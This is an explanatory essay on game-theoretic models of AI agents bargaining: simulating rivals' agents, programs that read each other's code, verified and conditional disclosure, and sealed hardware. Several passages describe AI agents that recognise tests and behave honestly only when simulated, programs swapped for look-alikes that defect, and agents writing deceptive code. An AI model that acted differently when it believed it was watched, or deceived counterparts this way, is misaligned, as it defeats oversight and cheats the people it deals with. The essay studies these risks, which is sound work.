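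The same can happen in bargaining. In the earlier dispute, where A is strong with probability s, B could simulate A's agent to find the lowest offer it accepts. If the agent answers as A would, B learns whether A is strong and offers just enough, so no dispute ends in a fight. But if A expects the simulation, it can instruct its agent to refuse anything under 0.7 whether A is strong or weak. B then offers 0.7 and keeps 0.3, because fighting would give it only 0.3 − 0.2s on average. There are still no fights, but at s = 0.3 B gets 0.3, compared with 0.38 when it could not simulate, so B might prefer not to simulate the agent.

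This happens because a simulator who has seen the other side's plan chooses the best response to it. Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulators always behave this way, and acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. If B could credibly threaten to fight over an unfair demand, A would have less to gain from making one. Without such threats, simulation favours the simulated side whenever there are two equilibria and each side prefers a different one. If someone pays one side to simulate, only the equilibrium that the other side prefers remains, but this also prevents the failures that occur when each side plays for a different equilibrium.

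Simulation can hurt both sides if cooperation depends on keeping something private. Suppose two people could found a company that earns each 100. One of them would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to jail, so the other partner won't guess. But a partner who could easily simulate the choice of password would steal the money. The first person would expect this and refuse to found the company. In bargaining, a reservation price is a similar secret, and an agent given its owner's reservation price may reveal it when someone runs a copy of the agent.

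In some games, both sides gain only if simulation has an intermediate price. This can happen when either side can refuse to take part, and the deal would be unfair to one side without simulation and to the other with constant simulation.

### Agents that randomise

Alice's programmer could tell her exactly what the AI would do, but that may be impossible if the AI uses unpredictable random numbers. Simulating a program that plays rock, paper, scissors at random would show only that each move has a probability of one third, which doesn't help to beat it. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random.

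Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, found that simulation can lose its whole benefit when the simulated agent can randomise unpredictably. In their version of the trust game, an honest deal earns Alice and her partner Bob $20,000 each. If Bob's AI cheats, it takes $100,000 from Alice. Simulation costs $2,000 and reveals only the probability that the AI will cheat.

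Suppose Bob plans to use an AI that is always honest. He could replace it with one that is honest 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after a simulation. He can keep lowering its honesty to about 83.5 per cent, just above the point at which Alice would expect to lose money by trusting it. She would need 85 per cent to recover the $2,000 simulation fee, but she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the AI, so it doesn't affect her decision. Because she can foresee all this, she won't pay for a simulation, and she walks away as she would in the game without one.

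The paper extends this result to any game in which the simulated agent sees the other side's move before acting and never chooses a response when another would be better for both sides. In such games, learning the agent's probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both sides than the existing ones.

The result changes if Alice can partly trust Bob. Suppose she can choose a safer arrangement in which honesty earns each side $10,000 and cheating moves only $25,000 from her to Bob. Suppose also that Bob's AI can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. If the AI is honest less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice prefers the safer arrangement, which is worse for Bob. So Bob mostly uses an AI that is honest 88 per cent of the time, but sometimes uses one that always cheats. Alice sometimes simulates the AI and otherwise chooses the safer arrangement without simulating. With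 these payoffs and a simulation cost of $2,000, Bob uses the cheating AI 8 per cent of the time and Alice simulates 31 per cent of the time. She gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200. Simulation can also help if the two sides have to choose the same project as well as trust each other, because Alice can see which project Bob's AI will choose.

Randomizing can protect a secret from a simulator that learns only probabilities. If the founder of the company picks a password at random, a partner who simulates the founder this way can't steal it. Hammond's team and Kovařík therefore found games in which this weaker kind of simulation helps both sides but perfect prediction does not. Randomizing doesn't protect a bargainer's reservation price, because the price is a fact about the bargainer and not the result of a random draw by its agent.

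### Simulations inside simulations

In the models so far, only one side can simulate the other. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two AI agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma before they play it. If there is only one simulation, they still defect, because after watching it they know that they are in the real world, where nobody will respond to what they do.

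The solution is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. The device has a small chance, such as 1 per cent, of not starting each new simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Every agent, real or simulated, cares only about what happens in the real world. An agent that has watched some simulations can't tell whether it is real or is being watched by another pair of agents, and the probability that it is real is only 1 per cent.

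Suppose both agents cooperate unless a simulation has shown someone defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that defects gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents watching it defect in response, and the real payoff is 1. When the probability of being real is 1%, defecting earns 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable as long as that probability is at most one half.

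Kovarik and colleagues proved that joint simulation is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. Joint simulation therefore shares the strengths and weaknesses of repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels if everyone knows exactly how many simulations there will be.

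It also permits extortion. One agent could threaten to defect unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. The victim would average a payoff of about 2.7 and the extortionist about 3.2, but the victim would go along because resisting would leave it with about 1. If the chance that the device won't start a simulation is low enough, the extortionist could make the victim tolerate exploitation almost two-thirds of the time.

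Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to improve outcomes in practice, because both sides would have to agree to it and neither would agree without expecting to gain. The need for agreement would protect a bargainer from doing worse than it would without simulation, but the bargainer could still end up with almost none of the additional gains.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player's program receives the other's code and then chooses an action. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in 2004. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, illustrate it with a very short program for the prisoner's dilemma:

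> Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise defect.

If both players submit this program, they each get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program compares texts and doesn't have to predict anything, so it also avoids the problem of two strategies that each depend on the other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in three works before Tennenholtz's, the earliest from 1984.

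Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other can sustain any combination of payoffs the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to hold it down. In bargaining over 100, for example, both sides could submit a program that asks for its side's agreed share if the two texts match and for all 100 if they don't. This would support a 70–30 split as well as an equal one. Reading each other's programs would let the two sides enforce an agreement, but they would first have to agree on the text, which is the original bargaining problem.

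Programs that compare texts are also fragile. If two people write slightly different versions of the cooperative program, the programs defect against each other.

One remedy is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs would cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the existence of the proof would make its conclusion true. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that in such a case the proof does exist. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this and many related results by computer. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

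Simulation is easier to apply. A program can cooperate without simulating the other program with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise run the other program and copy what it does. Two such programs always cooperate with each other. Each simulation may start another, but the chain ends when one program cooperates without simulating, after 19 simulations on average. A program that always defects against one of them gets a payoff of 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2.

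This approach fails with three players. Each program has to run two others, each of those runs two more, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. If a program runs only one of the others and that one defects, the simulation doesn't show whether that player is cheating or punishing the third. Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then sustain nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without shared random numbers, no program that relies on simulation can achieve the full range.

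AI systems can already read simple strategies from code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. The models did worse on programs that randomise. Newer models would probably do better, but these programs are far simpler than an LLM agent.

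Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had LLM agents write programs to play against each other. The agents revised their programs after seeing the opponent's previous one. Only agents instructed to deceive often wrote feints, code designed to mislead its reader, and they did not earn much more than their opponents. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match, then relied more on the history of play. When bargainers meet repeatedly, access to code may therefore matter most at the start.

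### Partial access and hidden changes

Most real bargainers would see only part of a rival's program, or would be able to question it without seeing its code. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial access by giving each program a probability for each program it might face. They tested eight programs in the prisoner's dilemma. With full access to code, every simulated population evolved towards full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With partial access, more transparency generally led to more cooperation. This need not hold when the two sides are dividing a surplus, as the bargaining models with a fixed p show.

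They also proved that access to a program achieves nothing if each player can make its program take any action without changing what the other side observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, leaving aside those in which players choose programs at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player could replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same and defects. So it matters whether the other side can see the parts of the program that determine how it will act in the real encounter.

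Questioning a program often doesn't meet this standard. Duclaux and colleagues note that if a rival sees only a program's responses to certain test cases, the owner can change its responses to all other cases without detection. Testing can deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish the real case from the tests. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the owner could also supply false code or change the program after sharing it.

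### Can an agent tell a simulation from reality?

Alice's simulation was useful because Bobble's AI could not tell it from a real deal. Suppose instead that Bobble can build an AI that recognises a fraction r of simulations, behaves honestly in those and cheats otherwise. Even if Alice simulates every time, this AI earns Bobble $150,000 × r on average, while an honest one earns $25,000. So if the AI recognises more than one simulation in six, no amount of simulation will keep Bobble honest, and Alice should walk away. The threshold is low because cheating pays six times as much as honesty; if it paid only twice as much, the threshold would be one half.

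Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that advanced language models can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them. Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in a real deal than these bargaining models assume.

In their work on joint simulation, Kovarik and colleagues argue that an AI agent can in principle be fooled into treating a simulation as real. All its information about its surroundings arrives as a stream of bits, and a simulation could supply the same bits. Developers already test many simple programs that cannot distinguish a test from real use.

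They take the practical difficulty more seriously. In their example of an easy case, Alice and Bob each want to donate more to a charity if the other does too. Both authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each submits a program that receives a list of numbers from earlier simulations and returns the amount to donate. As long as Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its answer will move any money. But if the programs had to make the payments themselves from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to copy the banks' systems to simulate them convincingly.

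Bargaining over a single price could be easy to simulate without an agent noticing if both agents ran on a sealed computer and exchanged only numbers. An agent that negotiates by email, follows market prices and looks up its counterpart online would have many more ways to detect a simulation. It might be possible to restrict the agent to information that a simulation can reproduce, but it would then lose much of what makes it a good negotiator.

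Even a perfect simulation shows only how the agent will behave, and the agent may not know everything its owner knows. The two sides may therefore also need a way to disclose private facts under set conditions, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's work.

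## Models of verifying and disclosing private facts

Running a copy of an agent shows how the agent will behave, but in the strong-or-weak dispute B is mainly uncertain about a fact, namely whether A is strong. Suppose B can check this perfectly before making its offer. B then offers 0.7 to a strong A and 0.5 to a weak one, and A always accepts. The effect of the check depends on s, the probability that A is strong.

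| | s = 0.4, no check | s = 0.4, check | s = 0.6, no check | s = 0.6, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that end in a fight | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B's average result | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| A's result if weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A's result if strong | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

B gains 0.08 in both cases, but for different reasons. At s = 0.4, B would otherwise risk the low offer, and four disputes in ten would end in a fight in which the two sides lose a combined 0.2. The check prevents these fights, saving an average of 0.08 per dispute. At s = 0.6, B would otherwise avoid fights by offering everyone 0.7, so the check only moves 0.2 from each weak A to B.

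Verification can therefore remove waste or only redistribute value between the two sides, and B's willingness to pay for it doesn't show which. At s = 0.6, B would pay 0.05 for the check, even though the two sides together would end up 0.05 poorer. A weak A has good reason to resist the check in that case. A strong A has no reason to help in either case, because it gets 0.7 with or without the check.

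An imperfect check can prevent fights or cause them, depending on s. Suppose the check is right nine times in ten. At s = 0.4, it cuts the share of disputes that end in a fight from 40 per cent to 4 per cent. At s = 0.6, it raises that share from zero to 6 per cent, because B now makes the low offer whenever the check indicates weakness, and a strong A wrongly identified as weak will fight. B still prefers to have the check because it raises B's average payoff from 0.30 to 0.36.

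### Why silence can give a side away

If every strong A agrees to let B check, a weak A can't hide its weakness by refusing, because B will infer that any A who refuses is weak. Economists call this unravelling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can't see inside a box, but they know that it holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but can't lie. Suppose every number is equally likely and buyers pay a dollar per expected apple. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay $50 for a box. Sellers with more than 50 apples would do better to label their boxes with the number, which would leave an average of 25 apples in the unlabelled boxes. Sellers with more than 25 would then label theirs too, and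 so on until only the empty boxes had no label. Vague labels don't hide the number either. If a seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven.

This argument holds even for a monopolist that will never see its customers again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which data to show a buyer. In equilibrium the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

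If unravelling worked everywhere, AI tools that made claims provable would remove private information from bargaining without forced disclosure. But it depends on the demanding conditions Grossman assumes, that proof costs nothing and that a third party could confirm it. A seller can prove a diamond's weight this way, but not that the diamond will make its buyer happy. When quality can't be proved, a seller can sometimes offer a full warranty instead, provided that everyone can see whether the product has broken down.

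The buyer must also know that there is something to disclose. Milgrom's basic model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. AI could plausibly relax this limit on how much the buyer can take in, since an agent can read every record a seller hands over. It would help less with records the buyer doesn't suspect exist.

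### When unravelling stops

Suppose proving the number of apples costs the seller $10. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples now keep quiet, and buyers pay $10 for an unlabelled box. A seller with exactly 20 gets $10 either way. If proof costs $50 or more, nobody proves anything. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost prevents full disclosure only if it is so high that some sellers would rather let buyers assume the worst than pay for proof. A cost of a tenth of the box's value would not stop anyone, because every seller with any apples would still gain by paying it.

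*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, the side that receives it can end up worse off with better outside information, because that information can weaken the other side's incentive to disclose. B could therefore lose by acquiring a somewhat better AI forecast of A's strength if A would otherwise have proved that strength at its own expense.

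Unravelling also stops if proof may not exist. Suppose one apple seller in five can't prove how many apples are in the box, and buyers can't tell which sellers these are. A silent seller may have few apples or no proof, so buyers pay about $31 for an unlabelled box. Sellers who could prove they have fewer than 31 apples stay silent and pass for sellers without proof. This may be the most relevant obstacle for claims about AI capabilities, which are hard to measure. A state that offers no proof of what its systems can do may be hiding a weakness, or it may have no test that a rival would accept.

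In the strong-or-weak dispute, unravelling can fail even if proof is free and certain to exist. An apple seller with a full box gains by proving it because buyers then pay more. But a strong A that proves its strength gets an offer of 0.7, which is no more than it expects from fighting. It may as well stay silent, and if proof has any cost, it will. If it stays silent and s = 0.4, B keeps making the low offer, and 40 per cent of disputes still end in a fight.

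Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) studied this problem in general in *From Design to Disclosure*. In many negotiations, one side discloses evidence and the other then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the first side has revealed everything, the offer gives it no more than its reservation price, so full disclosure never benefits it. Ali and colleagues proved that equilibria in this setting can range from silence to full disclosure. Voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that the informed side could have produced by committing in advance to a rule for releasing information.

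Some forms of partial disclosure are better for both sides than silence. Suppose a buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the item costs the seller nothing. Without disclosure, the seller charges $50 and earns $25 on average, while the buyer gains $12.50. Now suppose buyers can prove that their value is below $50 without revealing the exact figure. The seller charges those who do so $25 and everyone else $50. The seller's average rises to about $31 and the buyer's to about $16, because some buyers who would have walked away now buy. If buyers proved their exact values, the seller would charge each of them the full amount, earning $50 on average and leaving buyers with no gain. A tool that proves a rough range may therefore be worth more to a bargainer in the buyer's position than one that proves the exact number.

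How the two sides divide the gains matters a great deal here. If A and B split the surplus equally once they knew the facts, a strong A that proved its strength would get 0.8, and unravelling would work again.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

Sometimes a side can't prove one thing without revealing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton built their model of conditional disclosure around a dispute of this kind, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, works through it in full. The dispute has the same structure as the strong-or-weak dispute, except that A, the side whose strength is hidden, also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess A's army would find out which.

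Suppose that B would gain 0.05 and A would lose 0.15 if B made a sneak attack on the right place, and that B would lose more than 0.05 if it attacked the wrong place. B would not attack on a guess, but once its inspectors had found the weak point, it would attack whether or not the two sides had settled. A strong A that let the inspectors in would get an offer of 0.7 and lose 0.15 to the attack, leaving it with 0.55. Even an equal split of the surplus would leave it with only 0.65. It can get 0.7 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, so it does. At s = 0.4, fights are as common as if no inspection were possible.

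B would like to promise not to attack, but it would have a reason to break that promise once it knew where to strike. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give each side a device that can bind its owner to a course of action and disclose its owner's private information. The commitment and the disclosure can both depend on the other side's device. For example, A's device could disclose A's strength and weak point only if B's device has already ruled out an attack and committed B to offering 0.8 to a strong A, in which case both sides avoid the fight.

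The example requires both a way to verify A's strength and a binding commitment by B. If B bound itself to offer 0.8 to a strong A but could not verify strength, a weak A would claim to be strong. If A could disclose but B could not bind itself, the attack would follow. A would not need the conditional device if it could prove its strength without revealing anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton state that a strong country would then prefer to prove its strength, but by their own assumptions it would be indifferent, for the reason Ali and colleagues give. To prefer proof, it would also need some share of the savings.

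DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a counterpart of Tennenholtz's theorem on programs that read each other. Under a similar condition, conditional devices can support any efficient outcome, even in settings like Myerson and Satterthwaite's, where full efficiency is impossible without verified disclosure. As with Tennenholtz's theorem, which outcome the two sides will choose remains open. In the settlement that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, A's share matches its chance of winning, which is 0.8 if it is strong and 0.6 if it is weak. At s = 0.4, this leaves B with 0.32 on average, slightly less than the 0.34 it gets by gambling on a low offer, so B would agree only if A used its device to threaten a fight otherwise. A device that gave a weak A 0.5 would raise B's average to 0.38 and leave nobody worse off than before, but a weak A would prefer the first device.

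They also describe a program that could serve as such a device, adapted from the one that usually copies its simulated opponent. It discloses and cooperates if it finds that the other program will do the same. With a small probability it does so unconditionally, which makes it slightly exploitable. If that probability is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

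In practice, showing the other side a program may also reveal the secrets stored in it, because a neural network has no cleanly separated part that contains only its strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both programs in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report what the two programs would do, and the box deletes its contents if any copy tries to send out something that a program has refused to disclose. They published the idea in 2023 and regarded it as an ideal that no AI system or human institution could then meet.

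### Agents that inspect a secret inside sealed hardware

A more concrete version of the box, designed for the sale of inventions, appeared in 2025. An inventor can't get a good price for an idea without describing it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem in 1962. It resembles A's problem with the inspectors, because in both cases proving a claim means giving the other side something it can exploit.

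In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that each side send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's owner. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which evaluates it before the two bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything, so even a buyer's agent that fully understood the invention can't keep that knowledge, an assurance no human negotiator could offer.

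Suppose an invention is worth $100,000 with the buyer's investment and $40,000 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps $40,000. Inside the hardware, the agents split the $60,000 surplus equally, so the inventor gets $70,000 and the buyer gets $30,000. Stephenson and colleagues proved that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the hardware is secure enough and the agents serve their owners faithfully.

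They considered letting the inventor prove selected properties of the invention cryptographically, but found two drawbacks. First, the buyer has to know what the invention is in order to ask the right questions. A buyer who sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline might assume it is a forklift, and discover after paying that it is an elephant. Second, proving even one property may give too much away. During the Second World War, proof that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded would have saved a rival programme a great deal of wasted effort.

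The parties can still bargain tactically with sealed hardware. The buyer could give its agent a budget of only $45,000, so that the agent really cannot pay more. An inventor who could make $40,000 alone might accept, but the buyer would lose any invention whose owner could make more than $45,000 alone. Stephenson and colleagues note that inventors could also respond by revealing less. The spending limit therefore recreates the commitment problem from the earlier models.

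Budgets also protect a buyer whose agent makes mistakes. In the paper's example, where inventions are worth between 0 and 1, random payment errors eliminate the buyer's expected gain once they reach a size of 0.4 without a budget cap, or 0.6 with one. This analysis assumes the errors are accidental. A rival's agent that could persuade the buyer's agent to overpay would be a worse problem, although the cap would still limit the loss.

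To let the hardware protect more valuable secrets, Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing each secret among several providers, so that a certain number would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a one-in-five chance of detection, a single provider can be trusted only with secrets worth up to a quarter of the penalty for getting caught. If five providers would have to collude, the limit rises to about ten times the penalty. The formula treats their chances of detection as independent, so a design flaw common to all the providers' chips would make it unreliable. For secrets above the limit, they recommend revealing only a part. That may work for an invention with several components, but it would hardly work for the location of a weak point whose loss could decide a war.

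Sealed hardware also relies on cryptography to hide data and to sign certificates of what is running inside. AI systems found weaknesses in some cryptography during 2026. In July, for example, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack affected no system in use. Still, anyone who encrypts a long-term secret has to consider whether the encryption will hold for as long as the secret matters.

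An invention made of information can be loaded whole into the hardware, where the buyer's agent can test it. With an army, the hardware could process a report on A's forces without leaking it but couldn't tell whether the report was true, so someone would still have to inspect the forces. The agreed terms also reveal information. If the agents settle on 0.8 for A, B learns that A is strong, though not where its weak point lies, and could use that knowledge in their next dispute.

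The agents themselves must recognise when disclosure is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to represent an inventor and answer a buyer's question about the invention. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average scores over 2,000 runs were as follows.

| What the inventor's agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
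|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. Their responses to a successful check varied widely: Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as it did on an unsupported claim, while GPT-4o disclosed about 70 per cent less. An unsupported claim raised disclosure almost as much as a confirmed one, which is the most worrying result because a dishonest buyer could make the same claim. Bottazzi and Park ran the experiment outside secure hardware and supplied the results of the check themselves, so a model that stayed guarded after a successful check was not necessarily making a mistake. In an earlier trial with the negotiation game Diplomacy, AI players formed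 fewer and weaker alliances when they could talk confidentially, the opposite of what Bottazzi and Park had expected.

### Proving what an agent measured and what rule it followed

In ordinary trade, both sides may soon use agents that estimate what a product is worth to the buyer. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who give their agents fixed rules before the agents receive any information. The seller's rule sets what share of the product's value to leave the buyer, and the buyer's rule sets what share to demand, but each agent uses its own estimate of that value. Even if both rules specify 20 per cent, the agents may fail to trade because their estimates differ.

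In one of Xie's examples, a product is worth either $100 or $300 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's agent gets a signal of the value that is right 78 per cent of the time, and the buyer's agent gets one that is right 72 per cent of the time. If the seller's signal is high and the buyer's is low, the seller's agent estimates the value at $256 and asks for $205, while the buyer's agent estimates it at $156 and will pay no more than $125.

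The seller could now prove either that its agent followed the 20 per cent rule or that its agent received a high signal. Proof of the rule rules out overcharging, but the buyer's agent still values the product at $156, so there is still no deal. With proof of the signal, the buyer's agent raises its estimate to $216 and its limit to $173. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the seller's agent hasn't taken the buyer's low signal into account. If both signals were provable, the two agents would agree on a value of $216 and trade at $173. Neither proof would show what the product is actually worth.

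Proof of the rule matters more when the dispute is about trust. In another of Xie's examples, the seller chooses between a flexible pricing rule and a restrained one, and the buyer chooses whether to demand at least 5 per cent of the value or at least 25 per cent. Without proof, the seller picks the flexible rule and the buyer demands at least 25 per cent. When the seller can prove which rule its agent followed, it adopts the restrained rule, and the buyer lowers its demand to 5 per cent, which gives its own agent more freedom. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, on a scale where the product is worth 1 or 3. But the example shows only that such a shift is possible, because Xie assumes that a seller without proof gets only a fifth of the future benefit of restraint, and the buyer's choice depends on margins of less than 0.005.

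Proof of a high signal can also harm the buyer, because it gives the seller a reason to charge more for a sale that would have happened anyway. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023) on how a seller's knowledge of its customers affects profit and consumer surplus. They estimate that prices personalised by machine learning raised the seller's expected profit by 19 per cent compared with the best uniform price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23 per cent, although more than 60 per cent of consumers got a lower price.

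This affects how much verification a market will supply. A seller that pays for proof doesn't count what buyers save by not having to investigate, so it may provide too little. If proof mainly helps the seller charge more, it may provide too much, just as B would pay for a check at s = 0.6 that prevents no fights. Xie suggests also letting buyers prove that their limit is below a certain price without revealing their full valuation.

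## Models in which being easier to read gives reasons to hide

A weak side resists a check on its strength because it already has something to hide. In other models, players who start with no secrets create some, or turn down free information. A person deciding alone would have no reason to do either. A farmer who hears a free weather forecast can always ignore it and plant as before, so on average the forecast can't hurt. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the 1950s. As stated in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), adding noise to an observation can't raise the expected payoff of someone who faces uncertainty but no other players.

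The theorem fails once other people react to what someone knows. Suppose a flood will destroy the crop of one of two farmers, with equal odds for each. They can agree to share the surviving crop, worth 100, so that each gets 50 for certain. If, before signing, they both learn from a forecast which field will flood, the lucky farmer won't sign. Before the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worse than a certain 50 for anyone who dislikes risk. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described losses of this kind in 1971.

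If only one farmer hears the forecast, the harm comes from the other farmer knowing this. The uninformed farmer will refuse to sign, suspecting that the informed one only wants a deal when about to lose. If the uninformed farmer didn't know about the forecast being heard, they would sign and the informed farmer would gain. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, proved that a player can't end up worse off in equilibrium if its own information improves while everyone else's stays the same, including what they know about whether the player has learned anything. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, also found that free information stops being harmful when players no longer have common knowledge of the game. A bargainer therefore has reason to learn in secret or, if it can't, to show the other side that it hasn't learned anything.

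### Arming in secret

Fearon's explanation of war starts with states that hide facts from each other. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) asked how those hidden facts arise. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in military capacity, and then bargain. The payoffs of a war depend on both states' military capacity. Meirowitz and Sartori proved that, in a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

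*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the logic with a game. In a version with invented numbers, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war destroys a fifth of it. Each can secretly arm at a cost of 0.09. An armed state beats an unarmed one with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.64 from fighting one. Two equally armed states each expect 0.4 from war.

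No predictable choice is stable here. If both states were sure to stay unarmed and split the prize equally, A could secretly arm, reject the split and fight, which would earn it 0.55 instead of 0.5. If both were sure to arm and split equally, A could secretly stay unarmed, saving 0.09, and still collect its half, because B would never test whether A had armed. If A were sure to arm and B sure not to, A would get the larger share, and it could keep that share without buying the weapons.

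So each state has to be unpredictable. With these numbers, each arms half the time. An armed state demands 0.64, and an unarmed opponent accepts. Two unarmed states split equally, and two armed states fight, so a quarter of disputes end in war. Arming and not arming both earn 0.43 on average. At first the uncertainty is strategic, because neither state knows what the other will choose. Once both have chosen, each state's choice is its private information.

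According to Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Investing in Failure*, Meirowitz and Sartori's theorem shows that equilibria carry a risk of war if and only if states randomise their investments. The theorem doesn't establish how large the risk is or which way of bargaining would reduce it most.

Inspectors who made all weapons visible would prevent war in this example, provided that states settle whenever they know each other's strength. But if an armed state then got 0.64 from an unarmed one, each state would do better by arming, whatever the other did. Both would arm, split the prize equally and end up with 0.41 each. That is slightly less than the 0.43 they get with secrecy, so neither state would want the inspectors, even though secrecy leads to war in one dispute out of four.

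Meirowitz and colleagues proved that peace talks can also make war more likely. If the chance that each state has armed is fixed, letting the two talk before they make their demands can prevent some wars. But talks make it safer to be strong, so more states arm, and for some values of the costs and odds this raises the overall probability of war. A mediator who cares only about settling the current dispute can avoid this side effect. Judging an AI negotiation tool only by how many crises it settles would miss any effect it has on how many states arm for the next one.

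### Refusing to look

A side can also gain by not knowing what its rival has committed to, because it can't give in to a demand it hasn't seen. But it wants the rival to see its own commitments. Wolitzky found the same two preferences in a model where both sides make claims.

AI agents that can read each other's code could easily show each other their commitments. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) for the point that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. This argument is informal, but the model with a fixed demand of 70 gives a precise example of it, because that demand is worth making only if the other side is likely enough to see it.

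Two such commitments can be incompatible. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, two AIs can each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may make the commitment before either learns of the other's.

DiGiovanni argues in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) that looking at a rival's commitment before making one's own may not prevent a clash, even for agents that can make any commitment credible and have no private information. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to divide 100, and a fight would leave each with 20. Alice has registered her program on a server that both trust. Bob has three ways to avoid a clash.

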